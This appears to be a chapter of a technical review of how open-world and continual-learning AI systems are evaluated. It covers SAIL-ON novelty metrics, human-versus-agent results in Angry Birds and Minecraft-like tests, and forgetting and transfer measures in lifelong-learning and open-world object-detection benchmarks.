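| ONRP (overall NRP) | All | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| INRP (initial NRP) | First 10% | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.44 |
| OPTI (overall PTI) | All | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) | 0.60 |
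| IPTI (initial PTI) | First 10% | 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.40) | 0.47 |
| APTI (asymptotic PTI) | Last 10% | 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.40) | 0.66 |

At first the agent does slightly worse than the baseline, perhaps because it is trying things out. By the end it scores nearly twice as much. A single average would not show this recovery, which matters when deciding how closely to supervise the agent just after a change.

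The programme needed both formulas because NRP depends on whether a change makes the task harder or easier. Pinto and colleagues call a change a hazard if even the best agents do worse after it than the baseline did before it, and a bonus if they can do better. In one hazard case, an agent had a very low NRP but ended with a PTI of 0.74, which means it scored almost three times as high as the baseline did after the change. In a bonus case, another agent's NRP suggested that it had passed the baseline's old level, but its PTI was 0.49 because the baseline, which had no means of adapting, had done just as well after the change.

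The definitions also changed during the programme. Pinto and colleagues wrote NRP as a share, like PTI, so that 0.5 meant equality. *Program Metrics* uses a plain ratio for both NRP and APTI, and measures the agent only on the last 100 samples of a test. If those samples are the last tenth of the altered instances, the agent in the example gets quite different results from each version:

| Version | NRP | Comparison with the baseline at the end |
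|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| DARPA SAIL-ON | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Holder and colleagues | 0.75 (ONRP) | 0.66 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows, so scores from different SAIL-ON papers are comparable only if the papers apply the same formula to the same part of the trial.

### What the scores leave out

All five performance metrics depend on the choice of baseline. If the evaluators had picked a more fragile baseline that fell to 0.20, the same agent's OPTI would have been 0.75 instead of 0.60. If they had picked a robust one that fell only to 0.60, the agent's OPTI would have been 0.50, and it would have appeared to have no advantage. A weaker baseline that scored 0.60 before the change would raise ONRP to 1. A vendor could honestly report any of these numbers and still mislead a buyer unless it also named the baseline and gave the raw scores.

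PTI is especially uninformative when the baseline fails completely. In the military scenario, an agent gets 1 for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for losing an aircraft without destroying the target. If the baseline always scores 0, an agent that always aborts has a PTI of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, the same as an agent that always destroys the target. PTI also understates improvements over a strong baseline. An agent with 98% accuracy makes a fifth as many errors as a baseline with 90%, but its PTI is only 0.52.

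None of the formulas includes the agent's own score before the change, so their results can reflect general skill rather than adaptation. Suppose a change halves the scores of the baseline agent and a stronger player, and neither adapts. If the baseline falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the stronger player from 0.96 to 0.48, the stronger player gets an OPTI of 0.55. Kejriwal and Thomas avoided this problem in their Monopoly trials by measuring the percentage change in each agent's own win rate. But by that measure, a poor player whose win rate never changes looks better than an excellent one whose win rate drops slightly.

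The eight metrics also do not directly measure how fully an agent recovers in the end. In the worked example, the agent finishes at 0.76, or 95% of the baseline's original 0.80. ONRP is lower because it includes the difficult early period, and APTI is not measured relative to performance before the change. The version of NRP in *Program Metrics* did measure this percentage.

The metrics cover two of Senator's four steps, detection and accommodation. They do not measure whether the agent characterised the change correctly or now has an accurate model of the world. This is a serious gap for an investigator, because an agent that recovers by luck or general caution can score the same as one that worked out what had happened. Pinto and colleagues planned to add measures of characterisation.

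Resetting the agent after every trial makes the trials comparable but rules out any test of antifragility. Each change also lasts until the end of the trial, so the evaluators never test whether an agent that has learned to play Monopoly with three dice can still play with two.

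## What agents and people achieved on open-world tests

When researchers tested people and AI agents on the same open-world tasks, people adapted to sudden changes much faster. The most detailed comparison comes from NovPhy, the Angry Birds test that covers all eight of SAIL-ON's novelty types.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

Gamage and colleagues applied eight novelties to each of five kinds of physical task. In these tasks, the player destroys pigs by applying one force or several, or by making objects roll, fall or slide. Each altered level needs a different solution from the ordinary level, and the player cannot avoid the effects of the change.

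The 11 agents tested were three hand-written programs from an annual Angry Birds competition, seven learning agents, and one that shot at random. Each agent played 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations of novelty and task. Each trial had up to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 altered ones. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, played trials of only one to four ordinary levels and four altered ones.

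Several of the learning agents were versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each possible shot is. One version stayed fixed after its initial training, another kept training after the change, and the last used NAPPING, an added component for open-world learning. The table gives the share of levels each passed in the second half of the altered sequence.

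| Novelty | People | Fixed DQN | DQN that keeps training | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| An existing air current pushes harder | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
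| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

Averaged over the eight novelties, people passed 84% of these levels and the DQN with NAPPING passed 44%. Ordinary retraining raised the DQN's average only from 15% to 19%. Holder and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which the DQN uses, typically needs millions of attempts, but here the DQN had 40. NAPPING did better than people on the magnetic blocks, but it had ten times as many altered levels to learn from. After four of those levels, its pass rate was still below theirs.

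The zeros occurred because the agents with NAPPING aimed with a ready-made planner that calculates the launch point needed to hit a target under ordinary conditions. When the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, the planner gave the wrong answer, and the agents had no way to correct it. The random agent, at 3%, did better under reversed gravity than any of the other ten. Someone who saw only the 44% average could not tell that the agent failed completely on two kinds of change, or that both failures came from one component its developers had supplied.

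The evaluators told all seven learning agents when the change came, so a failure to detect it cannot explain these results. The other four agents had to infer the change from a shift in their pass rates. The best of them, a competition program called Datalab, correctly detected it in about 45% of trials, after about eight altered levels. People detected it in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first altered level. This comparison somewhat favours people, because they had at most four ordinary levels in which they could raise a false alarm, while the agents had up to 40.

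### Spotting novelty in a Minecraft-like world

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tests systems that only receive images and so cannot learn from the results of their own actions. Its images show what an agent saw as it gathered materials and built a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft, a task of roughly 60 actions. Some episodes included unfamiliar objects, such as jukeboxes or explosives, or a new kind of tree that yields more wood. The new object was often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the picture.

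Feeney and colleagues trained five detectors on ordinary images and tested them on single frames. They counted a quarter of the frames as novel, roughly the share in a typical altered episode. Each detector gives an image a novelty score, so its results depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. They tried a low threshold that catches 95% of novel frames and a high one at which at least 80% of alarms are correct.

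| Detector | What it treats as novel | False alarms on ordinary frames, low threshold | Novel frames caught, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Images it reconstructs badly | 78% | 2.7% |
| One-class SVM | Images outside a boundary around ordinary ones | 90% | 0% |
| NDCC | Images far from every known class | 91% | 2.6% |
| ODIN | Images that make a classifier less confident | 100% | 0.1% |
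| Deep ensemble | Images that make five classifiers less confident on average | 100% | 2.9% |

Out of 1,000 frames, 250 show something new. At the low threshold, the autoencoder detects about 238 of them but raises 585 false alarms. At the high threshold, it detects only seven and raises about two false alarms. NDCC had the highest area under the curve, the measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model, but the autoencoder raised fewer false alarms than NDCC at the low threshold.

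Detectors did better when they could judge whole episodes. In another experiment, Feeney and colleagues tested changes to the gameplay itself and combined the images with the game's own data on positions and materials. With a threshold at which 95% of alarms were correct, the best combined detector caught 75% of altered episodes, after an average of about 13 frames. It also raised false alarms in 22% of ordinary episodes. The alarms were mostly correct because, as the published rates imply, about 85% of the test episodes contained a novelty. If only one episode in 20 did, the share of correct alarms would be

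(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22) ≈ 0.15.

This detector would do badly in a SAIL-ON trial, where one early false alarm spoils the result. If its errors were independent, it would have only about an 8% chance of completing ten ordinary episodes without a false alarm.

Feeney and colleagues also tested a simple form of characterisation, in which a system sorts images into known and new classes. Although they gave the best system the number of new classes, it correctly sorted only 42% of the images from new classes, compared with 84% from known ones. It grouped many of the new objects with the standard scenes.

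### Three agents that revise what they expect

Three SAIL-ON teams built agents that, unlike NovPhy's neural networks, plan with an explicit description of how the world works. This lets the agents notice when a prediction fails, and two of them can also revise the description.

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called HYDRA. In Angry Birds, HYDRA identifies the pigs and blocks on the screen, then adds assumptions about what it cannot see, such as a gravity of 9.8 and ten health points for each pig. It uses this model to plan a shot and predict the result, then compares the prediction with what happened. It also checks for unfamiliar observations and a decline in its own performance. When the mismatch is large enough, HYDRA searches for changes to the model that would make its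 predictions match what happened, and plans the next shot with the revised model.

Suppose the bird keeps landing short. HYDRA could explain this by raising the value for gravity or by lowering the bird's launch speed. An engineer can inspect the revised model and see which number changed, which is much harder with a neural network's weights. This would help an investigator work out why an agent began to behave differently.

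HYDRA still depends on some foresight from its designers. Mohan and colleagues advise them to model as many relevant features of the environment as they can, since a novelty could affect any of these features. But each added feature slows planning, and nobody can include them all. HYDRA can change gravity if it is a number in the model, but it has a harder time accommodating a new force that the model does not describe.

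*A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that combines neural networks with symbolic planning. The researchers tested it in PolyCraft, the version of Minecraft that NovelCraft also uses. The planner predicts the effect of each step, and a failed prediction triggers novelty detection and adaptation. For example, if a new fence stops the agent on its way to a tree, the failed step shows that its description of the world is wrong somewhere. The agent can then reason about what would have happened under other conditions, or use reinforcement learning to find new behaviour. Its vision system supplies information about what is in the scene.

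*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that represents the rules of its world as a computer program. When observations contradict the program, the system generates small edits and estimates how well each explains what it saw. It then plans with the edited program by simulating many possible sequences of moves, and adjusts the rules of thumb that guide this search. As more observations arrive, it refines both the explanation and the plan.

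Suppose a Monopoly player throws 15, which is impossible with two ordinary dice. One edit adds a third die, which makes a throw of 15 about 4.6% likely. Another replaces both dice with eight-sided ones, which makes it about 3.1% likely. If both edits seemed equally plausible beforehand, the agent should now slightly favour the third die. If someone later throws a two, the agent should drop the third-die explanation, because three dice cannot total less than three.

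The three agents cannot be ranked by their reported gains, because they faced different changes in different games. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted quickly, after few interactions, to "certain types of novelties" in Angry Birds, Minecraft and a three-dimensional CartPole. Loyall and colleagues report that Coltrane recovered its earlper performance and sometimes exceeded it, both in their own demonstrations and in an outside evaluation. Holder and colleagues judge that experiments in PolyCraft demonstrated the strengths of the architecture that Goel and colleagues built. The retrospective gives no scores for the agents, so a buyer cannot tell from it how much better any of them did than its baseline.

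### Language-model agents on altered computer tasks

SAIL-ON's agents predate today's language-model agents, and its interactive tests were mostly games. In 2026, Singh and colleagues tested language-model agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Several other groups had tested such agents with preset kinds of disturbance, such as missing tools. Singh and colleagues instead looked for assumptions the agents made in successful runs, then changed the computer so that one of those assumptions no longer held. For instance, if an agent always saved its work in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only.

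The language model GPT-5.5 generated the changes. The researchers kept a change only if the original solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 could solve the altered task at least once. This left 345 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks from three benchmarks. Seven models attempted every task five times.

All seven did worse on the altered tasks in every benchmark. On the largest set, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53%. Rankings also changed. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the ordinary tasks than Kimi-2.6 (95% against 93%) but fewer of the altered ones (62% against 75%).

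Singh and colleagues selected changes that break a known solution, so the size of the drop does not show how often real software changes defeat agents. Their test also differs from a SAIL-ON trial. The change is there from the start, so the agent's expectations come from its training rather than from a run of ordinary tasks just before, and the test does not measure how often an agent raises a false alarm.

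Singh and colleagues also tried to train a model directly to adapt. Standard training raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36% to 57% on ordinary tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the same tasks, the model reached 28% on the altered tests with almost no loss on ordinary ones. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same generator altered both the training and test tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of change it makes. On a second benchmark, altered by the same generator, success rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

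### Recovery without detection

Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that an agent's recovery does not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. Part of the evidence from NovPhy supports this. When the air current pushed harder in single-force tasks, players only had to adjust their aim slightly, and those who did not notice the change adapted as well as those who did. But this was the only one of the 40 combinations of change and task type in which adapting was independent of noticing. In several others, the longer people took to notice the change, the worse they did.

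An agent can also detect a change and still fail the task. Datalab correctly detected inverted gravity in 44% of trials but passed none of the altered levels. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can carry on with the task, though detection may still be useful if it alerts a person who can.

### Whether it helps to know what changed

SAIL-ON's agent teams developed ways to characterise novelty, but Holder and colleagues report that these did not significantly improve adaptation. By contrast, when Singh and colleagues told language-model agents exactly what had changed, without suggesting what to do about it, the agents recovered an average of 72% of their lost performance on the largest benchmark.

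That experiment measured the combined benefit of noticing a change and understanding it. Singh and colleagues separated the two by examining what the agents did at each step. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose it in 79% of runs and revise its strategy in 78%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55% and 47%. This is weaker evidence than the disclosure experiment, because GPT-5.5 is generally the more capable model and a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled the steps.

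The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since "characterisation" can mean different things. In SAIL-ON's last phase, it meant naming one of the eight types. A player cannot work out where to aim from the label "environment", but can from knowing that gravity has reversed. The lesson is therefore plausible for broad labels but should not be extended to specific diagnoses, which HYDRA and Coltrane need to repair their models.

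An agent's score can recover even when its diagnosis is specific but wrong. If HYDRA attributes a short shot to stronger gravity when the real cause is a slower launch, its next shot may still land correctly. The mistake could show up later, when HYDRA has to predict how fast a block will fall. An investigator would therefore want to check the diagnosis even after the score recovers.

### Acting and only perceiving

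Holder and colleagues also consider interactive and perceptual tasks fundamentally different. An agent that can act gets feedback from each move and can try things out, while one that only labels images needs someone to supply the correct labels. In NovPhy, acting let people detect changes they could not see, such as magnetic blocks, although this generally took longer because they had to take a shot first. NovelCraft's detectors worked on recordings, so they could not turn for a better look or cut down an odd tree. The two tests differ in too many other ways to measure how much the ability to act matters.

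The ability to act helps only if the agent uses it well. In the language-model tests, the agents that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more steps on altered tasks than on ordinary ones, while the weakest took less than one extra step. The weaker agents were also more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed.

### Agents that never relied on what changed

The results for NovPhy's colour change are probably an example of the robustness that Holder and colleagues found in some SAIL-ON agents. The fixed DQN, which did not learn during the trial, passed 65% of the levels with recoloured objects, about the same as the version that kept training. Gamage and colleagues explain that the new colour barely affected what the agents needed to do.

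For a user, this kind of robustness can be better than adaptation, because the user doesn't have to put up with poor performance while the agent learns. But tests of adaptation tend to exclude it. NovPhy's levels force the player to deal with the change, and Singh and colleagues discarded changes that left the original solution working. In their tests, successful runs that bypassed the change were rare, at 2.7% or less. A developer who removed a fragile assumption from a product would get little credit on such a test.

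Robustness to one change is also weak evidence of robustness to another. The fixed DQN that coped with new colours passed 6% of levels when a fan appeared and none when the slingshot moved.

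## How lifelong-learning benchmarks measure retention and transfer

Lifelong-learning benchmarks test whether an agent keeps its earlier abilities after it adapts to a change, which SAIL-ON's trials did not test. After the system learns each task in a sequence, researchers test it on all of the tasks, including those it has yet to learn. The system usually has little or no access to the data from earlier tasks while it learns a new one.

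### The accuracy matrix

Most early work on sequences of tasks reported only the average performance across them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed recording every test result in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the system has learned task i.

Suppose the vendor of the X-ray reader teaches it to spot tuberculosis, then fractures, then lung nodules. Each task is a yes-or-no question, so an untrained system would be right half the time.

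| Tested after learning | Tuberculosis | Fractures | Nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Fractures | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Nodules | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate three scores from the matrix. With T tasks, the average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

ACC = (1/T) Σ R(T, i) = (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.737

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the system learned it and the end of the sequence:

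BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] = [(0.60 − 0.90) + (0.75 − 0.88)] / 2 = −0.215

A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. A positive one means that later tasks improved earlier abilities.

Forward transfer compares the accuracy on each task just before the system trains on it with b(i), the accuracy of an untrained network:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] = [(0.56 − 0.50) + (0.54 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.05

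This formula measures only the head start on a new task. If a system began no better than chance but then learned to recognize fractures twice as fast because it had already learned to recognize tuberculosis, it would get no credit for the faster learning.

An average score across tasks doesn't show whether a system forgot an old task or failed to learn a new one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of two systems trained on two tasks, one after the other. One system ends with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other ends with the reverse. Both average 50%, but one forgot the first task and the other never learned the second.

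Backward transfer can mislead too, because a system that learns little has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested several methods on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. They varied the number of passes through each task's training data.

| Method | ACC / BWT, one pass | ACC / BWT, five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 0.53 / −0.08 | 0.43 / −0.40 |
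| A small separate network for each task | 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights | 0.55 / −0.19 | 0.61 / −0.11 |
| Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores old examples and avoids updates that would increase the error on them | 0.86 / +0.05 | 0.89 / −0.02 |

The separate networks forgot nothing but were still much less accurate than GEM. With ordinary training, using five passes instead of one raised the average accuracy straight after learning a task, which is ACC − ((T − 1)/T) × BWT, from about 0.61 to 0.81. But the network then forgot so much that its final average accuracy was lower than with one pass.

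None of the three scores uses every entry in the matrix, and in the X-ray example none uses the 0.70 for tuberculosis after the second task. If that entry had been 0.50, no better than guessing, all three scores would be unchanged, even though the hospital might have used that version for a year. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) mentions newer tests that track a system's worst performance during training, which would catch such a drop.

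A hospital or regulator would do better to ask for the whole matrix. The vendor could then promise a minimum performance after each update for each ability the system has already learned, so that good results on nodules could not make up for a sharp drop on tuberculosis.

### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme applied similar measures to agents that act for a reward. *L2Explorer* (2022), which describes a test environment for such agents, lists five:

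| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | How well the agent keeps its performance on a task it has learned |
| Forward transfer | How much experience of one task helps with another that comes later |
| Backward transfer | How much a new task improves performance on an earlier one |
| Performance relative to a single-task expert | How the agent compares with one trained only on the task in question |
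| Sample efficiency | How much experience the agent needs to reach its best performance, compared with the expert |

Researchers alternate learning blocks, in which the agent practises a task, with evaluation blocks, in which they test the agent. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) applies lifelong-learning metrics to an agent for real-time strategy games. It expresses transfer as a ratio, and a value above one means that experience helped. Ratios make it easier to compare games with different scoring systems, but they do not show absolute performance. An agent whose reward rises from 1 to 2 has the same ratio as one whose reward rises from 40 to 80. Comparing the agent with a single-task expert partly makes up for this.

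The programme's systems were weak at retention. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) reports results for 18 configurations of these systems, which reached the thresholds for lifelong learning in 52 of 90 measurements. Thirteen of the 18 reached the threshold for forward transfer, but only three reached the one for performance maintenance. The paper calls this unsurprising, because a system that changes readily to learn new things has more trouble keeping old ones. The development teams already knew that retention counted, because they had used the same metrics to guide their work.

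### Three settings of very different difficulty

A claim that a system "does not forget" means little unless the developer also says what information the system is given when it is tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the system is always told which task it faces, as when a doctor tells a system that reads X-rays to check for a fracture. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same but the inputs change, as when the hospital buys a new scanner. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, and the system has to choose among all the diseases it has learned.

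Researchers can run task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental tests on the same data. In Split MNIST, a common benchmark, they divide the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and train a system on the pairs in order. In the task-incremental version, the system is given the pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. In the domain-incremental version, it has to make a distinction that applies to every pair, such as whether the digit is odd or even. In the class-incremental version, it has to identify which of the ten digits the image shows.

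| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one pair after another | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| A separate network for each pair | 99.6% | – | – |
| Training on all the digits at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

EWC is nearly perfect in the first setting but scores 20.6% in the last, about what a system would get if it recognised only the two digits it had learned most recently.

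Class-incremental learning is the hardest because the system has to tell apart classes that it never saw together. Suppose it first learns to distinguish 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3. Even if it keeps the first skill perfectly, it has never been trained to tell a 1 from a 2. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that EWC fails for this reason, since protecting old weights does not provide that comparison. Replay provides it by mixing stored images of 0 and 1 into the later training.

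In the task-incremental setting, forgetting is easy to avoid because developers can give each task its own network. On Split MNIST, separate networks did slightly better than EWC or replay. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that researchers often expect too little of methods in this setting, and that a method should have to beat separate networks by using what it learned on one task to help with another. A vendor who reports 99% retention in this setting may therefore have shown little more than what separate networks can achieve.

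### Identifying the task and classifying within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, analyse the difficulty of class-incremental learning mathematically and connect it to novelty detection. They split the system's prediction into two parts. The probability that an image x belongs to class j of task k is

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x).

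The first factor is classifying within a task, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is identifying the task. Suppose the X-ray reader learned tuberculosis and pneumonia as its first task, then collapsed lung and rib fracture as its second. Given an X-ray showing tuberculosis, it assigns a 95% probability to tuberculosis over pneumonia, but only a 60% probability that the image belongs to the first task. Its overall probability for tuberculosis is therefore 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

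Kim and colleagues measure error with cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the errors from the two parts add up:

−ln 0.57 = −ln 0.95 − ln 0.60 ≈ 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.56.

About nine-tenths of the error comes from identifying the task. Making the reader better at telling tuberculosis from pneumonia would barely help.

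To identify which task an image comes from, a system needs to judge, for each task, whether the image belongs to one of that task's classes. This is out-of-distribution detection, with the other tasks' classes treated as out of distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that good detection of this kind yields good task identification, and vice versa. Good class-incremental learning therefore requires both good classification within each task and good out-of-distribution detection, and the two together are sufficient.

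The theorem requires such a system only to distinguish between the tasks it has learned, not to recognise something entirely new. The X-ray reader could separate its four conditions perfectly and still label COVID-19 as pneumonia. Kim and colleagues state this limit explicitly and extend the theory to systems that must also be able to answer "none of these", which do need to detect unfamiliar classes.

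Kim and colleagues also tested the connection between detection and accuracy on 100 image classes divided into ten tasks. They took 13 existing methods and applied ODIN, a technique that adjusts a trained network's outputs and is meant to improve detection. Detection improved in some methods and worsened in others, and accuracy moved in the same direction in 12 of the 13. For example, one method's detection score (area under the curve) rose from 86.0 to 88.2 and its accuracy from 53.7% to 55.3%. The remaining method became more accurate although its detection got worse. They attribute this to a strong bias towards recent tasks that ODIN happened to correct.

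A method can have a good detection score and still be inaccurate. Before the adjustment, two of the methods had almost the same score, about 78, but one was 41% accurate and the other 9%. The score averages the results of detectors evaluated separately, so it may not show that one task's detector is systematically more confident than the others and is chosen too often.

### Open-world object detection

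Researchers have combined the detection of unknown classes with class-incremental learning most actively in object detection, where a system draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. In the usual protocol, the system trains on images in which people have labelled only some of the classes. At test time it should name objects from those classes and mark other objects as "unknown". The researchers then provide labels for some of the unknown classes, train the system on them and test it again. After four rounds, all 80 classes are known.

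The main measure of openness is unknown recall, the share of labelled objects from the unknown classes that the system finds and marks as unknown. The first method for the task, ORE (2021), has an unknown recall of only 1.5% in the first round when a component that leaked information about the unknown classes is removed. In *OW-DAR*, Ye, Xi and Luo (2026) report 52.1% for their method, against 33.3% for the best earlier method that did not use a large pretrained model. OW-DAR hides parts of the image's features and tries to reconstruct them. Background such as sky or wall is easier to reconstruct than objects are, so a large error suggests an object, even one that resembles none of the known classes.

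OW-DAR's mean average precision on the first set of classes fell 5.3 points, from 75.1 when it had just learned them to 69.8 after the second round. This drop measures forgetting by comparing a single below-diagonal entry of the matrix with the diagonal entry for the same classes.

Finding half of the unknown objects is a large improvement, but recall does not count false alarms, so a system could raise it just by drawing boxes everywhere. Ye and colleagues describe a rival method that marked large areas of wall and floor as unknown objects. They also report how often systems give unknown objects a known label and how much this harms precision on the known classes, but neither measure penalises a system for flagging a bare wall. Penalising this fairly would be difficult, because photographs contain many real objects that nobody has labelled, and a box around one of these is not a mistake.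 A hospital would still want to know how many of the system's "unknown" flags needed a radiologist's attention.

The protocol also does not test whether detecting an object helps the system learn it. The researchers supply the next set of labels whether or not the system detected those objects, so ORE and OW-DAR receive the same labels. Under Jafarzadeh and colleagues' definition, an open-world learner has to request the labels it needs, so what it learns depends on what it has detected.

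*EW-DETR*, from a 2026 computer-vision conference, describes a harder protocol, in which the surroundings change along with the classes. In one version, the system learns bikes and buses from photographs of sunny days, cars and motorcycles from clear nights, and people and riders from rainy nights. It may not store old images. Trucks remain unlabelled throughout and serve as the unknown class in every test. The final score, FOGS, is the average of three others, and on this sequence the paper's own method gets

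(73.6 for retention + 73.4 for openness + 18.7 for generalisation) / 3 = 55.2.

The average hides how badly the method recognises newly learned classes in different weather. The openness score is also less impressive than it looks, because it averages unknown recall with two terms that are high when the system rarely gives unknown objects a known label. A system that overlooked every truck would get 0 for unknown recall and 1 for each of the other terms, giving it an openness score of 67.

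Task order also matters. When the researchers shuffled the classes and weather conditions, generalisation ranged from 17.9 to 28.7, although retention and openness hardly changed. They attribute much of this variation to differences in the amount of data, since there were about 40 times as many images of clear nights as of rainy ones. A result from one order is therefore weak evidence about another, which matters in settings such as hospitals, where no one can choose the order in which diseases arrive.

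### Are the unknown classes really unknown?

A system may already have learned a class that is absent from a benchmark's training labels, because developers now often start from models pretrained on huge image collections. Ye and colleagues exclude a method based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web, because it may already have learned the names of the supposedly unknown classes. They treat SAM, a model that outlines objects without naming them, as a milder case. SAM may be unable to identify a skateboard, but it has learned to separate one from the background, which is much of what unknown recall measures.

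When other researchers added SAM to PROB, an earlier method, its unknown recall rose from 17.6% to 46.8%, which Ye and colleagues see as a sign of possible leakage. OW-DAR gained only about two points from SAM and reached 51.8% even with random candidate boxes, so its result does not seem to depend on what SAM learned in training. PROB's gain is harder to interpret, because SAM may have been trained on similar objects or may simply be better at outlining objects of any kind. The higher recall also came with more confusion, as PROB gave a known label to 6,109 unknown objects, up from 2,014.

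*EW-DETR* raises the same question in a weaker form. All the methods it compares start from networks pretrained with DINO or its successor, which learn from unlabeled images. If those images included trucks, only the label "truck" would be new to the system.

Whether it matters that a model saw a test's "unknown" classes during pretraining depends on the claim being made. If a hospital wants a product that flags unusual findings, a model that has seen many of them before has an advantage. But the test result is then evidence of broad prior knowledge, and it may not hold for a disease that emerged after the model was trained. To distinguish prior knowledge from an ability to recognize new classes as unknown, an outsider would need a record of the pretraining data or test classes more recent than the model.

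### Boundaries, memory limits and real dates

Critics of lifelong-learning benchmarks object that they make change too orderly. Researchers usually take an existing set of images, divide it by label and present the parts one after another. The digits 2 and 3 follow 0 and 1 only because the researchers chose that order. Many methods also rely on knowing when one task ends, since that is when they save a copy of the network or refresh their stored examples. In a hospital, the mix of patients changes gradually, without a clear boundary between tasks, and influenza returns every winter. In a 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues note that for many methods it is unclear how they could benefit when an old task returns.

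One response is task-free learning, in which the mix of tasks changes gradually. The X-ray reader might first see mostly tuberculosis, then an even mixture of tuberculosis and fractures, then mostly fractures. This removes the sharp boundary, but researchers usually still choose a fixed set of tasks and the schedule for mixing them.

The limits on memory are also questionable. Benchmarks commonly let a system store only a few old examples, but the 2024 review reports that companies tend to retrain from scratch on all their data, despite the cost. A vendor with a complete archive of scans has little reason to care which method works best with 100 stored images per class. The limit makes more sense for a small device, or for a vendor that has to delete patients' records. The limit also takes a different form for language-model agents that learn by writing notes instead of changing their weights.

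Computation may be expensive even when storage is cheap. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on one version of the digits benchmark in 11 seconds, while GEM took 77 seconds and EWC took 179. Van de Ven and colleagues describe measures of computation, energy and storage that could be reported alongside accuracy. A buyer could use these to compare a continual learner with plain retraining, the alternative most vendors would use.

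Other researchers have responded to the criticism by building benchmarks from timestamped data. CLEAR, a 2021 benchmark, sorts Flickr photographs by upload date, from 2004 to 2014. The system learns from one period and is then tested on images from the next. The differences between periods reflect changes that actually happened, such as those in the look of cameras, computers and clothes.

When each row and column of the accuracy matrix is a year, the entries just to the right of the diagonal also become important. The bottom row measures how well the final system handles years it has already trained on, but a hospital that installs the software in January wants to know how it will do on the coming year's patients. The entries just right of the diagonal measure this by testing a system trained through one year on the next. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use these entries only to calculate forward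 transfer, but in a dated benchmark the same entries are the closest thing to a forecast of performance in use.

When a benchmark orders its data by real dates, its designers still have to divide time into periods and provide the labels, and a record of ordinary years may contain no sudden change. A system could do well on ten years of slowly changing X-rays and fail in the first month of a pandemic. There is also a problem with pretrained models. One trained on web images from 2025 has probably already seen what computers looked like in 2014, so the benchmark's later periods would not be new to it.

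## Benchmarks for language-model agents that learn from experience

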